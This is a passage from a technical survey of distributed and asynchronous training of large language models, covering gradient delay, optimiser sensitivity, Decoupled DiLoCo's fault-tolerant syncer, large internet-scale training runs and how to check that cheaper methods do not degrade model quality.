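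The survey *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) describes a compromise called stale-synchronous training, in which fast workers may run ahead by a fixed number of steps and must then wait for the slowest. This limits the delay d, so a developer can choose a learning rate that suits that limit.

Theory later became more favourable to asynchrony. Older guarantees depended on the longest delay. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) proved guarantees that depend only on the number of workers. If nine workers are fast and a tenth takes a thousand times as long, the slow worker's gradient is about 9,000 updates old when it arrives. But it is only one update in about 9,000, and the method can give it a smaller step. Mishchenko and colleagues argue that in their settings asynchronous SGD outperforms the synchronous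 version, the opposite of what Google had measured with its larger groups of workers. The theorem compares guarantees for SGD and does not predict how good a particular network will be.

### Where asynchrony is now routine

Asynchronous training is now common in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Answers differ greatly in length, so a synchronous system would spend much of its time waiting for the longest. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls asynchronous reinforcement learning the standard way to scale such training, and its version runs 2.46 times faster per step than synchronous training. In asynchronous training, the machines that write the answers use a somewhat older model than the one being trained.

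Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a closely similar stability limit in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the learning rate and the number of updates S before the machines writing the answers received a new model. Every run remained stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when that product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above. The largest stable learning rate therefore fell roughly as 1/S. The mechanism differs from the one-parameter example because an old model also determines which answers the new one learns from.

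An unstable run can appear stable for a long time before it collapses. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, runs collapsed after 32 updates, while at 10⁻⁷ with S = 32, training improved for a period and collapsed only after 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, a run stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Most settings were run only once. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the collapse came after twice as many updates at the same learning rates. A developer can rely on the proportionality when changing S, but has to find the constant by experiment.

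### One step late in a pipeline

Allowing delay can also remove idle time inside a single worker. In pipeline parallelism, a batch passes through the groups of GPUs in small pieces. The later groups wait for the first piece to reach them, and the earlier ones wait at the end. Yang and colleagues give the share of time the GPUs are busy as N/(N + P − 1) for N pieces and P groups, which is 68% for 32 pieces and 16 groups. An asynchronous pipeline fills the gaps with the next batch, so some gradients are computed with older parameters.

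How old the gradients are depends on the schedule. In PipeDream, the original schedule, each group updates its layers as soon as it has a gradient, and the delay grows with the number of groups still ahead in the pipeline. A later schedule, PipeDream-2BW, updates only after a full batch, which makes every gradient exactly one update late. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten optimisers work with that delay. The table gives the losses of a 360-million-parameter model for four of them.

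| Optimiser | No delay | One step late | One step late, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 2.653 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |

The damage was 23 times as large with AdamW as with Muon. The stability formula, which halves the largest stable step for plain gradient descent, doesn't predict this difference because it doesn't cover either optimiser. AdamW was the usual choice when engineers first built asynchronous pipelines, which may explain why they came to regard delay as harmful in itself. A higher momentum coefficient reduced the damage across the optimisers. Zmushko and colleagues suspect that it gives each outdated gradient less weight relative to the accumulated history.

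They also tried to correct for the delay. The textbook approach uses a Taylor expansion: the gradient at the new parameters is roughly the old gradient plus the curvature times the distance the parameters have moved. Computing the curvature is too expensive, so the method uses the squared gradient in its place, multiplied by an adjustable constant λ. In these language models, gradients were around 10⁻⁵ and updates around 10⁻³. The correction is therefore about

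(10⁻⁵)² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹³,

a hundred-millionth of the gradient. With λ up to a million, the loss was the same to three decimal places as without any correction. Larger values made training worse. The mathematics behind the method is sound, but it takes knowledge of typical gradient sizes in a language model to see that the correction would be negligible.

A correction of the optimiser's update worked better. Let u(t) be the update that the optimiser computes from the gradient at step t. A delayed run applies u(t−1) at step t. By then it is clear that the previous step should have applied u(t−1) too, but it applied u(t−2). Adding the difference gives

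update at step t = 2u(t−1) − u(t−2).

If successive updates were 10 and 8, the corrected one is 6, which would be exactly right if updates kept shrinking by the same amount. The correction resembles error feedback, since each step makes up for the last one's error. It recovered 90% of what AdamW lost to delay and 71% of what Muon lost, but slightly hurt Adan. Applying the same formula to the gradients before the optimiser processed them made training diverge.

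In the one-parameter example, this correction hurts stability. It lowers the largest stable c from 1 to 0.62, as a second step of delay would. The strongest evidence in its favour comes from training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using Muon. With the same settings in each run, the final loss was 1.906 for synchronous training, 1.911 with the delay, and 1.906 with the delay and the correction. Zmushko and colleagues also prove that delayed Muon converges, but they assume a condition on the shape of the loss that, although weaker than convexity, a neural network may not satisfy.

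### Why Adam suffers from delay

Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, argue that Adam is sensitive to stale gradients because of the basis it works in, meaning the directions to which it assigns separate step sizes. Adam assigns a step size to each parameter. Suppose the loss rises steeply when two parameters increase together, and gently when one increases and the other decreases. Both parameters then have gradients of similar size, so Adam gives them similar step sizes, which cannot suit both the steep and the gentle direction. The model swings back and forth along the steep direction, so a gradient from a few updates ago often points the wrong way.

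An optimiser that worked with the sum and the difference of the two parameters could take short steps in one and long steps in the other. Basis rotation does this for whole weight matrices. It estimates the directions of high and low curvature from recent gradients, expresses each gradient in terms of those directions, applies Adam there and converts the result back. By default, it updates the estimate every ten steps.

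Jung and colleagues used the original schedule, in which delay grows with the length of the pipeline. They split a model with 95 million parameters into 32 stages and compared the number of steps it needed to reach a fixed loss with the number the same model needed in a single stage. The best existing method needed 4.24 times as many steps, and basis rotation needed 1.27 times as many. With cruder estimates of the directions, rotation needed between 1.66 and 2.55 times as many. The benefit grew with the accuracy of the rotation, which supports the explanation. Rotation needed 76.8% fewer steps than the best asynchronous alternative for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 81.7% fewer for one with 3 billion.

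Taking 1.27 times as many steps is acceptable if asynchronous training saves enough time per step. A synchronous pipeline with 32 stages and 32 pieces per batch is busy 51% of the time, so removing the gaps almost doubles the speed. Rotation therefore saves time overall if it lengthens each step by less than about 55%. With 4.24 times as many steps, asynchronous training would be much slower than synchronous training.

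These runs were short. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on only one token per parameter, while Zmushko and colleagues used 20 per parameter for their smaller models. But the results of both studies support the same explanation. SOAP also rotates the basis before applying an Adam-like step, and its loss rose by only 0.027 under a delay that raised AdamW's by 0.278. The results also show that the choice of schedule still matters. With 16 stages and the original schedule, even the best version of Muon in the first study ended with a loss more than 0.03 higher than synchronous training.

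### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets workers run out of step without using stale gradients. Each worker, or "learner", applies its gradients to its own current copy of the model, as in DiLoCo. Only the exchanges are asynchronous. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared model and the outer optimiser. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than the chips that do the training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the procedure:

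1. Each worker trains without pause. After every step it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment of the model.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until at least K workers have reported. K is the quorum.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others. This is the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from the workers that have reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
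5. It sends out the new fragment. Each worker overwrites its own version when the fragment arrives, without having stopped to wait for it.

The time to spare exists because the exchange of a fragment may last two training steps:

slack = 2 × time per step − time to reach the quorum − time to synchronise.

If each step takes 4 seconds, the quorum is reached after 1 second and synchronisation takes 3 seconds, the slack is 4 seconds. The syncer uses only part of this slack and leaves the rest as a safety margin. In the experiments, the window could last up to one step.

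Workers that run at different speeds contribute different amounts of training, so the syncer gives each one the weight

tokens × (tokens / steps).

Counting tokens in millions, a worker that took 24 steps of 2 million tokens has a weight of 96, and one that took only 20 such steps has a weight of 80. A worker that lost half its chips and took 24 steps of 1 million tokens has a weight of 24, a quarter of the first worker's, although it processed half as much data. The team reasons that the same number of tokens is worth more when processed in fewer, larger steps.

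### Averaging lengths and directions separately

The syncer also combines the changes in a new way. The team observed that different workers' outer gradients are almost at right angles to each other. The plain average of M outer gradients, each of length R, therefore has length only R/√M. With 16 workers, the shared model would move a quarter as far as with one, and the developer would have to retune the outer optimiser whenever the number of workers changed.

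Radial-directional averaging keeps the length constant. The syncer averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately, then scales the average direction to the average length. For two workers with outer gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3), the plain average is (1.5, 1.5), with a length of 2.1, while radial-directional averaging gives (2.1, 2.1), with a length of 3.

With 16 workers and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text from 52.7 to 54.5 and on images from 28.2 to 33.6. The gains were smaller with eight workers. The team kept plain averaging for the embedding table, whose outer gradients were often not at right angles. They also tried Iso-C, the merging rule that improved on averaging in tests by Horoi and colleagues, but it did worse than either kind of averaging in their setting.

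### Simulated failures

Decoupled DiLoCo mainly protects training runs from hardware failures. In ordinary data-parallel training, one failed chip stops the whole run. Elastic training drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, but all the chips still have to stop for tens of seconds while the system reconfigures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. If Decoupled DiLoCo divides these chips among eight workers, each worker has a failure about every three and a half minutes, and the other seven keep training while it recovers.

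The team simulated the failures in its experiments. A program generated a record of which chips would fail and when. The team then trained real models on thousands of real chips while following that record, reducing the batch whenever simulated chips were missing. The table shows the resulting goodput, the share of allocated time that the machines spend on useful steps.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
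|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 workers | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 99% | 93% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, going from 58% to 88% cuts the time needed for the same amount of training by a third. DeepMind's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares 88% with 27%, the figure for data-parallel training without elasticity, but the 58% for the elastic version is a fairer comparison. The simulator makes chips fail at random and independently, whereas a power cut or a faulty switch can take out many machines at once.

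Decoupled DiLoCo and elastic data-parallel training produced almost equally good models. With 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, while elastic data-parallel training scored 69.7 and 59.4. A mixture-of-experts model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo was also not noticeably worse. In shorter runs, the decoupled models scored slightly lower on images, with 47.2 against 49.3 for 5 billion parameters and 72 billion tokens. Longer training may close that gap, since a 2-billion-parameter decoupled model scored 0.6 points lower on images after 26 billion tokens but 1.5 points higher after 1.3 trillion.

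After the 5-billion-parameter models were trained further as assistants, the model that had gone through simulated failures scored lower than the data-parallel model on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4) but higher in mathematics (28.7 against 23.8). The two tied in programming.

### How long the syncer waits

One experiment tested the quorum on machines of unequal speed. Eight workers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens. Four used one generation of TPU, Google's own AI chip, and four used another. The slowest worker was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation in speed.

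| Quorum K | Grace window | Goodput | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With K = 8, the syncer waits for every worker, so the fast ones stand idle. Lowering K to 1 removes all the idle time but badly damages the model, which loses 3 points on text and almost 12 on images, where all seven tests get worse. With the grace window, goodput stays at 100% and the scores return to about the level of the synchronous run. The small lead over that run on text comes almost entirely from one test of yes-or-no questions.

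The damage comes from averaging too few workers at a time. Workers of unequal speed finish their steps at different moments, so a syncer that needs only one report usually has only one when it synchronises. It therefore synchronises much more often, each time with a single worker's changes. The shared model then moves in the direction of one worker after another, and the outer optimiser applies its momentum to changes that haven't been smoothed by averaging. If the syncer waits for up to one more step, several workers will have reported. The wait wastes no computing time because the workers keep training.

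Both settings with K = 1 have perfect goodput, so goodput alone gives a systems engineer no reason to prefer either. But the grace window, a waiting time that looks like an ordinary scheduling parameter, determined how good the model was. This matters for any attempt to divide the work between engineers and machine-learning researchers. The team also found that when workers differ in speed, the window works better than a higher quorum, which can leave machines idle.

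### Returning, borrowed and distant machines

After a short absence, a worker continues from its old state, and the regular fragments bring it up to date. After a longer one, it copies the model and the optimiser's running averages from a healthy worker, and stores any fragments that arrive in the meantime. The copy may be at most H steps old. In the two-site example, the model and two running averages total 480 gigabits at 16 bits per number and take 48 seconds to send over an otherwise idle 10 Gbps link. With H = 24 and steps of 4 seconds, the limit is 96 seconds, so the other workers don't have to wait. In elastic data-parallel training, every worker would stop for those 48 seconds.

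The same procedure lets a developer use machines that are free for only part of the day. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent workers and added up to 12 more at intervals, keeping the total amount of computing fixed. With 12 extra workers, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time and data-parallel training in 80%. Adding only one or two workers made data-parallel training slower, because copying the model and averaging gradients over long distances took more time than the extra machines saved. The scores barely changed in either case.

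Asynchronous runs are hard to repeat because the result depends on which worker's update arrives first. The syncer therefore records which workers took part in each exchange, with what weights, and when each update arrived. Replaying the record reproduces the run bit for bit, so engineers can investigate a fault in the model without recreating the delays that led to it.

DeepMind also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. A large gap is plausible because the gradient of such a model fills 192 gigabits at 16 bits per number. Each region in a ring of four sends 1.5 times that amount, which takes between 58 and 144 seconds for every step. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large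 data-parallel run over that distance would reserve more bandwidth.

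## Checking that the cheaper run has not produced a worse model

An engineer who speeds up an exact method can check the result number by number, as the team at Argonne does over 50 steps. An approximate method is expected to give different numbers, so the developer has to compare trained models instead, which takes a lot of computing and is easy to get wrong.

### Six checks

When a team reports that its method matches ordinary training, a reader can ask whether the comparison had the following features.

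| Check | An error it catches |
|---|---|
| Equal tokens and computation | The method gets credit for extra data. In the first DiLoCo experiments, eight workers read eight times as much text as the single worker. |
| A baseline tuned as carefully as the new method | The method beats a rival with a poor learning rate. Newer optimisers lost most of their apparent lead when Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly. |
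| Several seeds | A lucky run looks like an improvement. |
| Downstream tests as well as loss | One overall figure hides damage to a single ability. Decoupled DiLoCo without its grace window lost 3 points on text but almost 12 on images. |
| Tests after fine-tuning | The loss curve looks healthy, but the finished chatbot is poor, as with nanochat. |
| More than one model size | The developer assumes that a gap measured at one size holds at another. |

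The right baseline depends on the question. A developer choosing between ordinary training and training across four distant sites should compare those two. In the DiLoCo scaling study, the gap between them was 0.3% at 10 billion parameters. To find out how much dividing the work harms the model, the developer should compare four DiLoCo workers with one, where the gap was 0.5%.

Obeidi and colleagues measured how much tuning matters. They extended SparseLoCo to groups of weaker machines, with each group running one copy of the model as a pipeline, and cut the data passed between pipeline stages by 87.5%. For a model with 512 million parameters, the loss rose from 2.73 to 2.84 when they kept the old settings, and to 2.82 when they tuned them for the new method. Their baseline was SparseLoCo without this compression, so these increases exclude any caused by SparseLoCo itself.

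A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the initial parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. If these losses have a standard deviation of s, and a developer averages n runs of each method, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

s × √(2/n).

Suppose s, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same method, is 0.005. With one run of each method, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. With four runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.0035, and the same gap is almost three standard deviations. Few developers can afford to repeat a large run four times, but they can measure the variation on small models. They should treat differences of a few thousandths between single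 runs as ties.

Downstream tests are noisy as well. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 2.2 percentage points for a score of 44% on OpenBookQA, a science test with 500 questions, and 0.4 points for a score of 81% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of each of about 10,000 everyday descriptions.

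### What a small gap in loss costs

A loss gap of 1% sounds harmless, but it can take a lot of computation to close. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. For the two-site example, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives

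1.69 + 0.162 + 0.281 = 2.133.

Suppose a cheaper method ends with a loss of 2.153, which is 0.02 higher. To close the gap with more data, the last term has to fall from 0.281 to 0.261, so the number of tokens must grow by a factor of

(0.281/0.261)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.30.

The run then needs 260 billion tokens and 30% more computation, assuming the gap stays at 0.02 as training continues. Because the exponent is small, lowering the last term by 7% takes 30% more data.

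Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on the speed of the link. With H = 30, DiLoCo would finish the original run in 2.6 days and the longer one in 3.4. Exact training over the same 10 Gbps link takes 9.3 days even with perfect overlap, so the longer DiLoCo run would still save about six days. On a link fast enough for exact training to finish in 2.3 days, DiLoCo would take longer and use more computation for the same quality.

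Closing a smaller gap of 0.006, about the gap measured for DiLoCo with four workers at 10 billion parameters, would take 8% more tokens. A gap of any given size takes more tokens to close late in a long run, when the loss falls slowly. If the model had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, closing a gap of 0.02 would take 68% more tokens.

These figures are rough. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper and got different constants, which change the 30% to 47%.

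### Why small trials can mislead

Developers usually test a method on a small model, which tends to exaggerate the damage to quality, and with few workers, which tends to understate it. In the DiLoCo scaling study, the gap for eight workers was 3.9% with 35 million parameters but 1.1% with 2.4 billion, so a test on the smallest model might have led developers to reject a method that worked reasonably well on a larger one. With two workers and 550 million parameters, the gap was 0.2%, which would have led them to expect too little damage from eight workers at 2.4 billion. Horoi and colleagues' tests with up to 128 workers showed that the gap widens further in larger groups.

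The gap doesn't always shrink with model size. In experiments by Obeidi and colleagues, adding pipeline compression without retuning raised the loss by 0.07 at 178 million parameters and by 0.11 at 512 million. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the pattern found for DiLoCo may not hold for other methods.

A good trial therefore uses the intended number of workers from the start and varies the model's size. The developer can run all the workers in one data centre, because in a synchronous method the distance between them affects how long each exchange takes but not the resulting update.

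### Two runs over the internet

Two large public runs tested these methods under real conditions. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect spent 42 days training INTELLECT-1 on machines from 30 providers (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The other run trained Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest collaborative run of its kind.

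| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Workers | Up to 14, with 8 H100 GPUs each | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200 GPUs each |
| Link per worker | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up |
| Method | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit numbers | SparseLoCo, H = 30, 1.6% of entries, 2-bit numbers |
| Share of time computing | 83% worldwide, 96% within the United States | 94.5% |
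| Compared with | Other teams' models | Other teams' models |
| Ordinary run on the same data | None at this size | None at this size |

The systems results are strong. INTELLECT-1's workers trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, which typically took 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds worldwide. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but its workers needed only 70 seconds for each exchange, after every 20 minutes of training.

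The evidence on model quality is weaker. Jaghouar and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1's performance as comparable to ordinary data-parallel training, but they compared it only with models that other teams had trained on different data. On MMLU it scored 37.5%, ahead of LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and MPT-7B (26.8%), which were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag it scored 72.3%, behind both, although it was the largest of the three.

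The data may explain this pattern. More than half of INTELLECT-1's text, and 80% in the last phase, came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Such text probably helps more with exam questions than with everyday situations. DiLoCo could have raised the model's loss by a few per cent, and no one could tell from these scores.

Unlike the nanochat model, INTELLECT-1 responded to fine-tuning. Its MMLU score rose to 49.9%, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 8.1% to 38.6%. This rules out the worst kind of damage but is weaker evidence about smaller damage, because the fine-tuning also used the output of Llama-3.1-405B, a far stronger model.

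The closest comparisons for Covenant-72B are K2, which has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on 2 trillion. If we count six operations per parameter for each training token, Covenant-72B used 87% as much computation as K2 and 57% as much as LLaMA-2-70B. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
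| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| Competition mathematics, after fine-tuning | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| Hard reasoning tasks, after fine-tuning | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |

Lidin and colleagues say that these comparisons are "not fully controlled" and suspect that most of the differences come from data and training recipes. Their last phase of pretraining supports this. It used 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about a quarter of it instructions, and raised scores on the harder tests while slightly lowering some scores on the easier ones. They also report that small models trained with SparseLoCo scored higher on MMLU and the ARC science tests than models trained with AdamW on the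 same data. This comparison controls for data, but the models are too small for it to settle the matter.

The scores show that a model trained over home-grade connections can be about as good as respectable models from 2023 and 2024. They can't rule out that SparseLoCo made the model somewhat worse, because a comparison with K2 is far too coarse to reveal a loss gap of 0.02. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, closing a gap of that size in this run would take 54% more tokens, or about 600 billion.

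One problem appeared too late in the run for a short trial to have reached it. After about 110,000 local steps, the loss and several other measures began to level off. The team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

A missing control can also make a method look worse than it is. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet with DeMo. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the model scored 24.2% on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' tests, no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1, a quarter of its size, scored 32.7% in the same tests. The low score may be due to DeMo, the data or the settings, and only an ordinary training run on the same data could separate these causes.

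Scores from different papers also can't be compared directly. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU when Jaghouar and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, and 32.7% when Lidin and colleagues put none. This changed the score by more than most of the differences researchers are trying to measure between methods.

Using an ordinary training run of the same length as a control doubles the cost of the project. A cheaper option is to copy the model partway through training, continue one copy with each method for a few billion tokens, and compare the losses. This would miss damage that builds up slowly, but it would measure the current gap.

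### Two claims that need more checking

*DiLoCoX* applied similar methods to a model with 107 billion parameters over an emulated 1 Gbps network. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the team's claim of a 357-fold speed-up with "negligible degradation". The baseline is ordinary all-reduce on the same network, which no developer would use because two workers would need almost half an hour to exchange one 16-bit gradient. The team also trained the model only part of the way, so the result can't rule out a gap in quality that opens late in training, when the learning rate falls.

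In November 2026, the company Core Automation described training a model with about 32 billion parameters in *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*. The run used two sites some 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link. Sending a full 16-bit gradient over that link would take about 20 seconds, and light takes more than 70 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre.

The company reports about 1% fewer bits per byte with distributed training than with standard training. Bits per byte measures loss per byte of text instead of per token, so researchers can compare models that split text into tokens differently. Lower is better, so the company is claiming that the distributed run produced the better model.

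A 1% advantage is a bigger claim than it sounds. For a model of this size trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that standard training would need about 45% more tokens to match it. DiLoCo with two workers beat ordinary training by only 0.2% at 10 billion parameters. An advantage five times as large is possible, especially with a better optimiser, but then the optimiser might be the cause. The decisive comparison is with a single-site run that uses the same optimiser, the same data and an equally careful learning-rate search.

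### Do the largest runs use such methods?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities training models over the internet from large companies combining their own data centres. News reports often conflate the two.

The community runs are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest of them used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The estimate includes Consilience but not Covenant-72B, which used only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience by the six-operations rule.

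Meta has published the most detail of the large companies. Li and colleagues considered only exact methods, both for the existing runs on 100,000 GPUs and for future runs across regions. In the existing runs, only 11.3% of the traffic passed between buildings.

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newest cluster, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings in New Albany, Ohio, and trained the company's Muse models. The plan is for about a million GPUs, "all functioning in lockstep". That wording suggests synchronous training, though it describes the cluster and not the algorithm.

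Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, it is unclear how many there were or how far apart they were. Google's 2023 technical report on the model describes the training as synchronous, with data parallelism between large groups of chips. So training across several sites is not by itself evidence of an approximate method.

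Meta's figures help explain why a company with fast links would stay with exact training. Lee and colleagues report a goodput of more than 85% in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Recovering all the lost time would make pretraining at most 18% faster. In the two-site example, a loss gap just over 0.01 would cancel that gain. Local steps could also reduce the wait for the network within each step, but on fast links between nearby buildings, overlap already hides much of that wait.

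Failures are the stronger reason to change. Meta's runs had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, and later improvements raised the interval to 54,000. At that rate, a run on a million GPUs would still be interrupted about every three minutes. However, Google's simulations for Decoupled DiLoCo assumed failures about six times as frequent, at one per chip per year (8,760 chip-hours). If the two measures are comparable, a million of Meta's GPUs would fail about as often as 160,000 of Google's simulated chips. With about that many chips, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers raised simulated goodput by 10 percentage points over elastic data-parallel training, compared with 30 points at 1.2 million chips.

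Longer distances between data centres could lead developers to synchronise less often. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on networks that link data centres across regions. This work shows that runs will spread out, but not that developers will synchronise less often. Epoch AI's data-parallel plan for 23 sites is a feasibility estimate for a cluster that nobody has built.

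There are other exact options besides a faster link, such as changing which data crosses the slow one. In mixture-of-experts models, the gradients grow with the number of experts, while the data passed between pipeline stages stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore tried running the pipeline, instead of data parallelism, across the slow link. With 128 experts and the link between two clusters at a sixteenth of full capacity, this made training 49.4% faster. But for a dense model with 17 billion parameters, data parallelism across the link was 28.47% faster than the pipeline.

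Public documents show that Meta used exact methods between buildings for its largest documented runs, as Google did for its first Gemini model. Google has since developed Decoupled DiLoCo and tested it across four regions, so it is the company most likely to use such a method for a leading model. But this is an inference from its research, and the dense models in those experiments had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

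## Dividing the work between systems engineers and machine-learning researchers

Approximate methods change how a model learns, which suggests that nobody can work on distributed training without doing machine-learning research. That is true of some of the work but not all of it. People who use these methods do four different jobs:

- inventing a method, as Douillard and colleagues did with DiLoCo
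- adapting a known method to a new optimiser or a new type of model
- running a published recipe on their own machines
- diagnosing a run that has failed

The table takes decisions from each job and shows what systems knowledge, optimisation theory and empirical machine-learning knowledge contribute to them.

| Job | Decision | Systems knowledge | Optimisation theory | Empirical machine-learning knowledge |
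|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing | How Decoupled DiLoCo averages outer gradients | Averaging the lengths separately adds less than 0.05% to the traffic | M perpendicular changes of length R have an average of length R/√M | The changes are almost perpendicular, except in the embedding table |
| Inventing | How long its syncer waits | The time to spare in each exchange | Averaging more workers reduces noise | Without the grace window, image scores fall by about 11 points |
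| Adapting | Which optimiser to use with gradients one step late | The idle time that the delay removes | A limit for plain gradient descent | The delay harms AdamW 23 times as much as Muon |
| Running | Ring or tree all-reduce | Settles it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Running | The synchronisation interval H | The lowest useful value | Which way to move it when workers or data change | The highest harmless value |
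| Running | Bits per number | The traffic saved | How error feedback limits the damage | In Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits are harmless and 2 are far too few |
| Running | Batch size | The ratio of computing to exchange | Why the benefit levels off | The critical batch size |
| Diagnosing | A run that stops without an error message | Settles it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Diagnosing | A loss that stops falling, as in Covenant-72B | Whether a machine is at fault | Which settings could be responsible | Which one to change, and by how much |

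Most of these decisions depend partly on what people have learned by training models. An engineer running a published recipe can often copy a number that somebody has already measured, but people who invent or adapt a method have to measure it themselves.

### What the jobs involve

Decoupled DiLoCo shows how much a new training method can draw on ordinary systems engineering. It saves consistent copies of a run without stopping the workers, using an algorithm that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985 for distributed systems in general. It divides the model into fragments using a packing rule from scheduling theory, which guarantees that the largest fragment is at most a third larger than in the best possible division. Neither step depends on the numbers belonging to a model, but the averaging rule does, because it rests on an observation about the outer gradients of real models.

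Adapting a method to a different kind of model can raise questions that did not exist for the original one. Mixture-of-experts models usually have an extra term in the loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each worker can balance only its own tokens, so the experts could be unevenly loaded overall. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested the method on mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters, and describes its success as "potentially surprising".

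Even a change of batch size can require engineers to adapt a training recipe rather than just run it. Foreman compared AdamW with mano, a relative of Muon that needs less computation, on a 2-billion-parameter model. With 48 sequences per batch, mano had the lower loss, at 3.63 against 3.80. With 384 sequences, AdamW had the lower loss, at 2.71 against 2.88, because mano's learning rate suited only the smaller batch. An engineer who chose mano from the first result, then enlarged the batch to keep more machines busy and changed nothing else, would have ended up with the worse optimiser.

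Failed runs need very different responses. In May 2026, one of Argonne's runs stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, stopped the run, replaced a machine and started again without human help. The failure of an 80-billion-parameter run was harder to explain. The run broke down at step 5 with the mano optimiser, step 9 with AdamW and step 14 with SophiaG. The gradient became infinite one step before the loss looked unusual.

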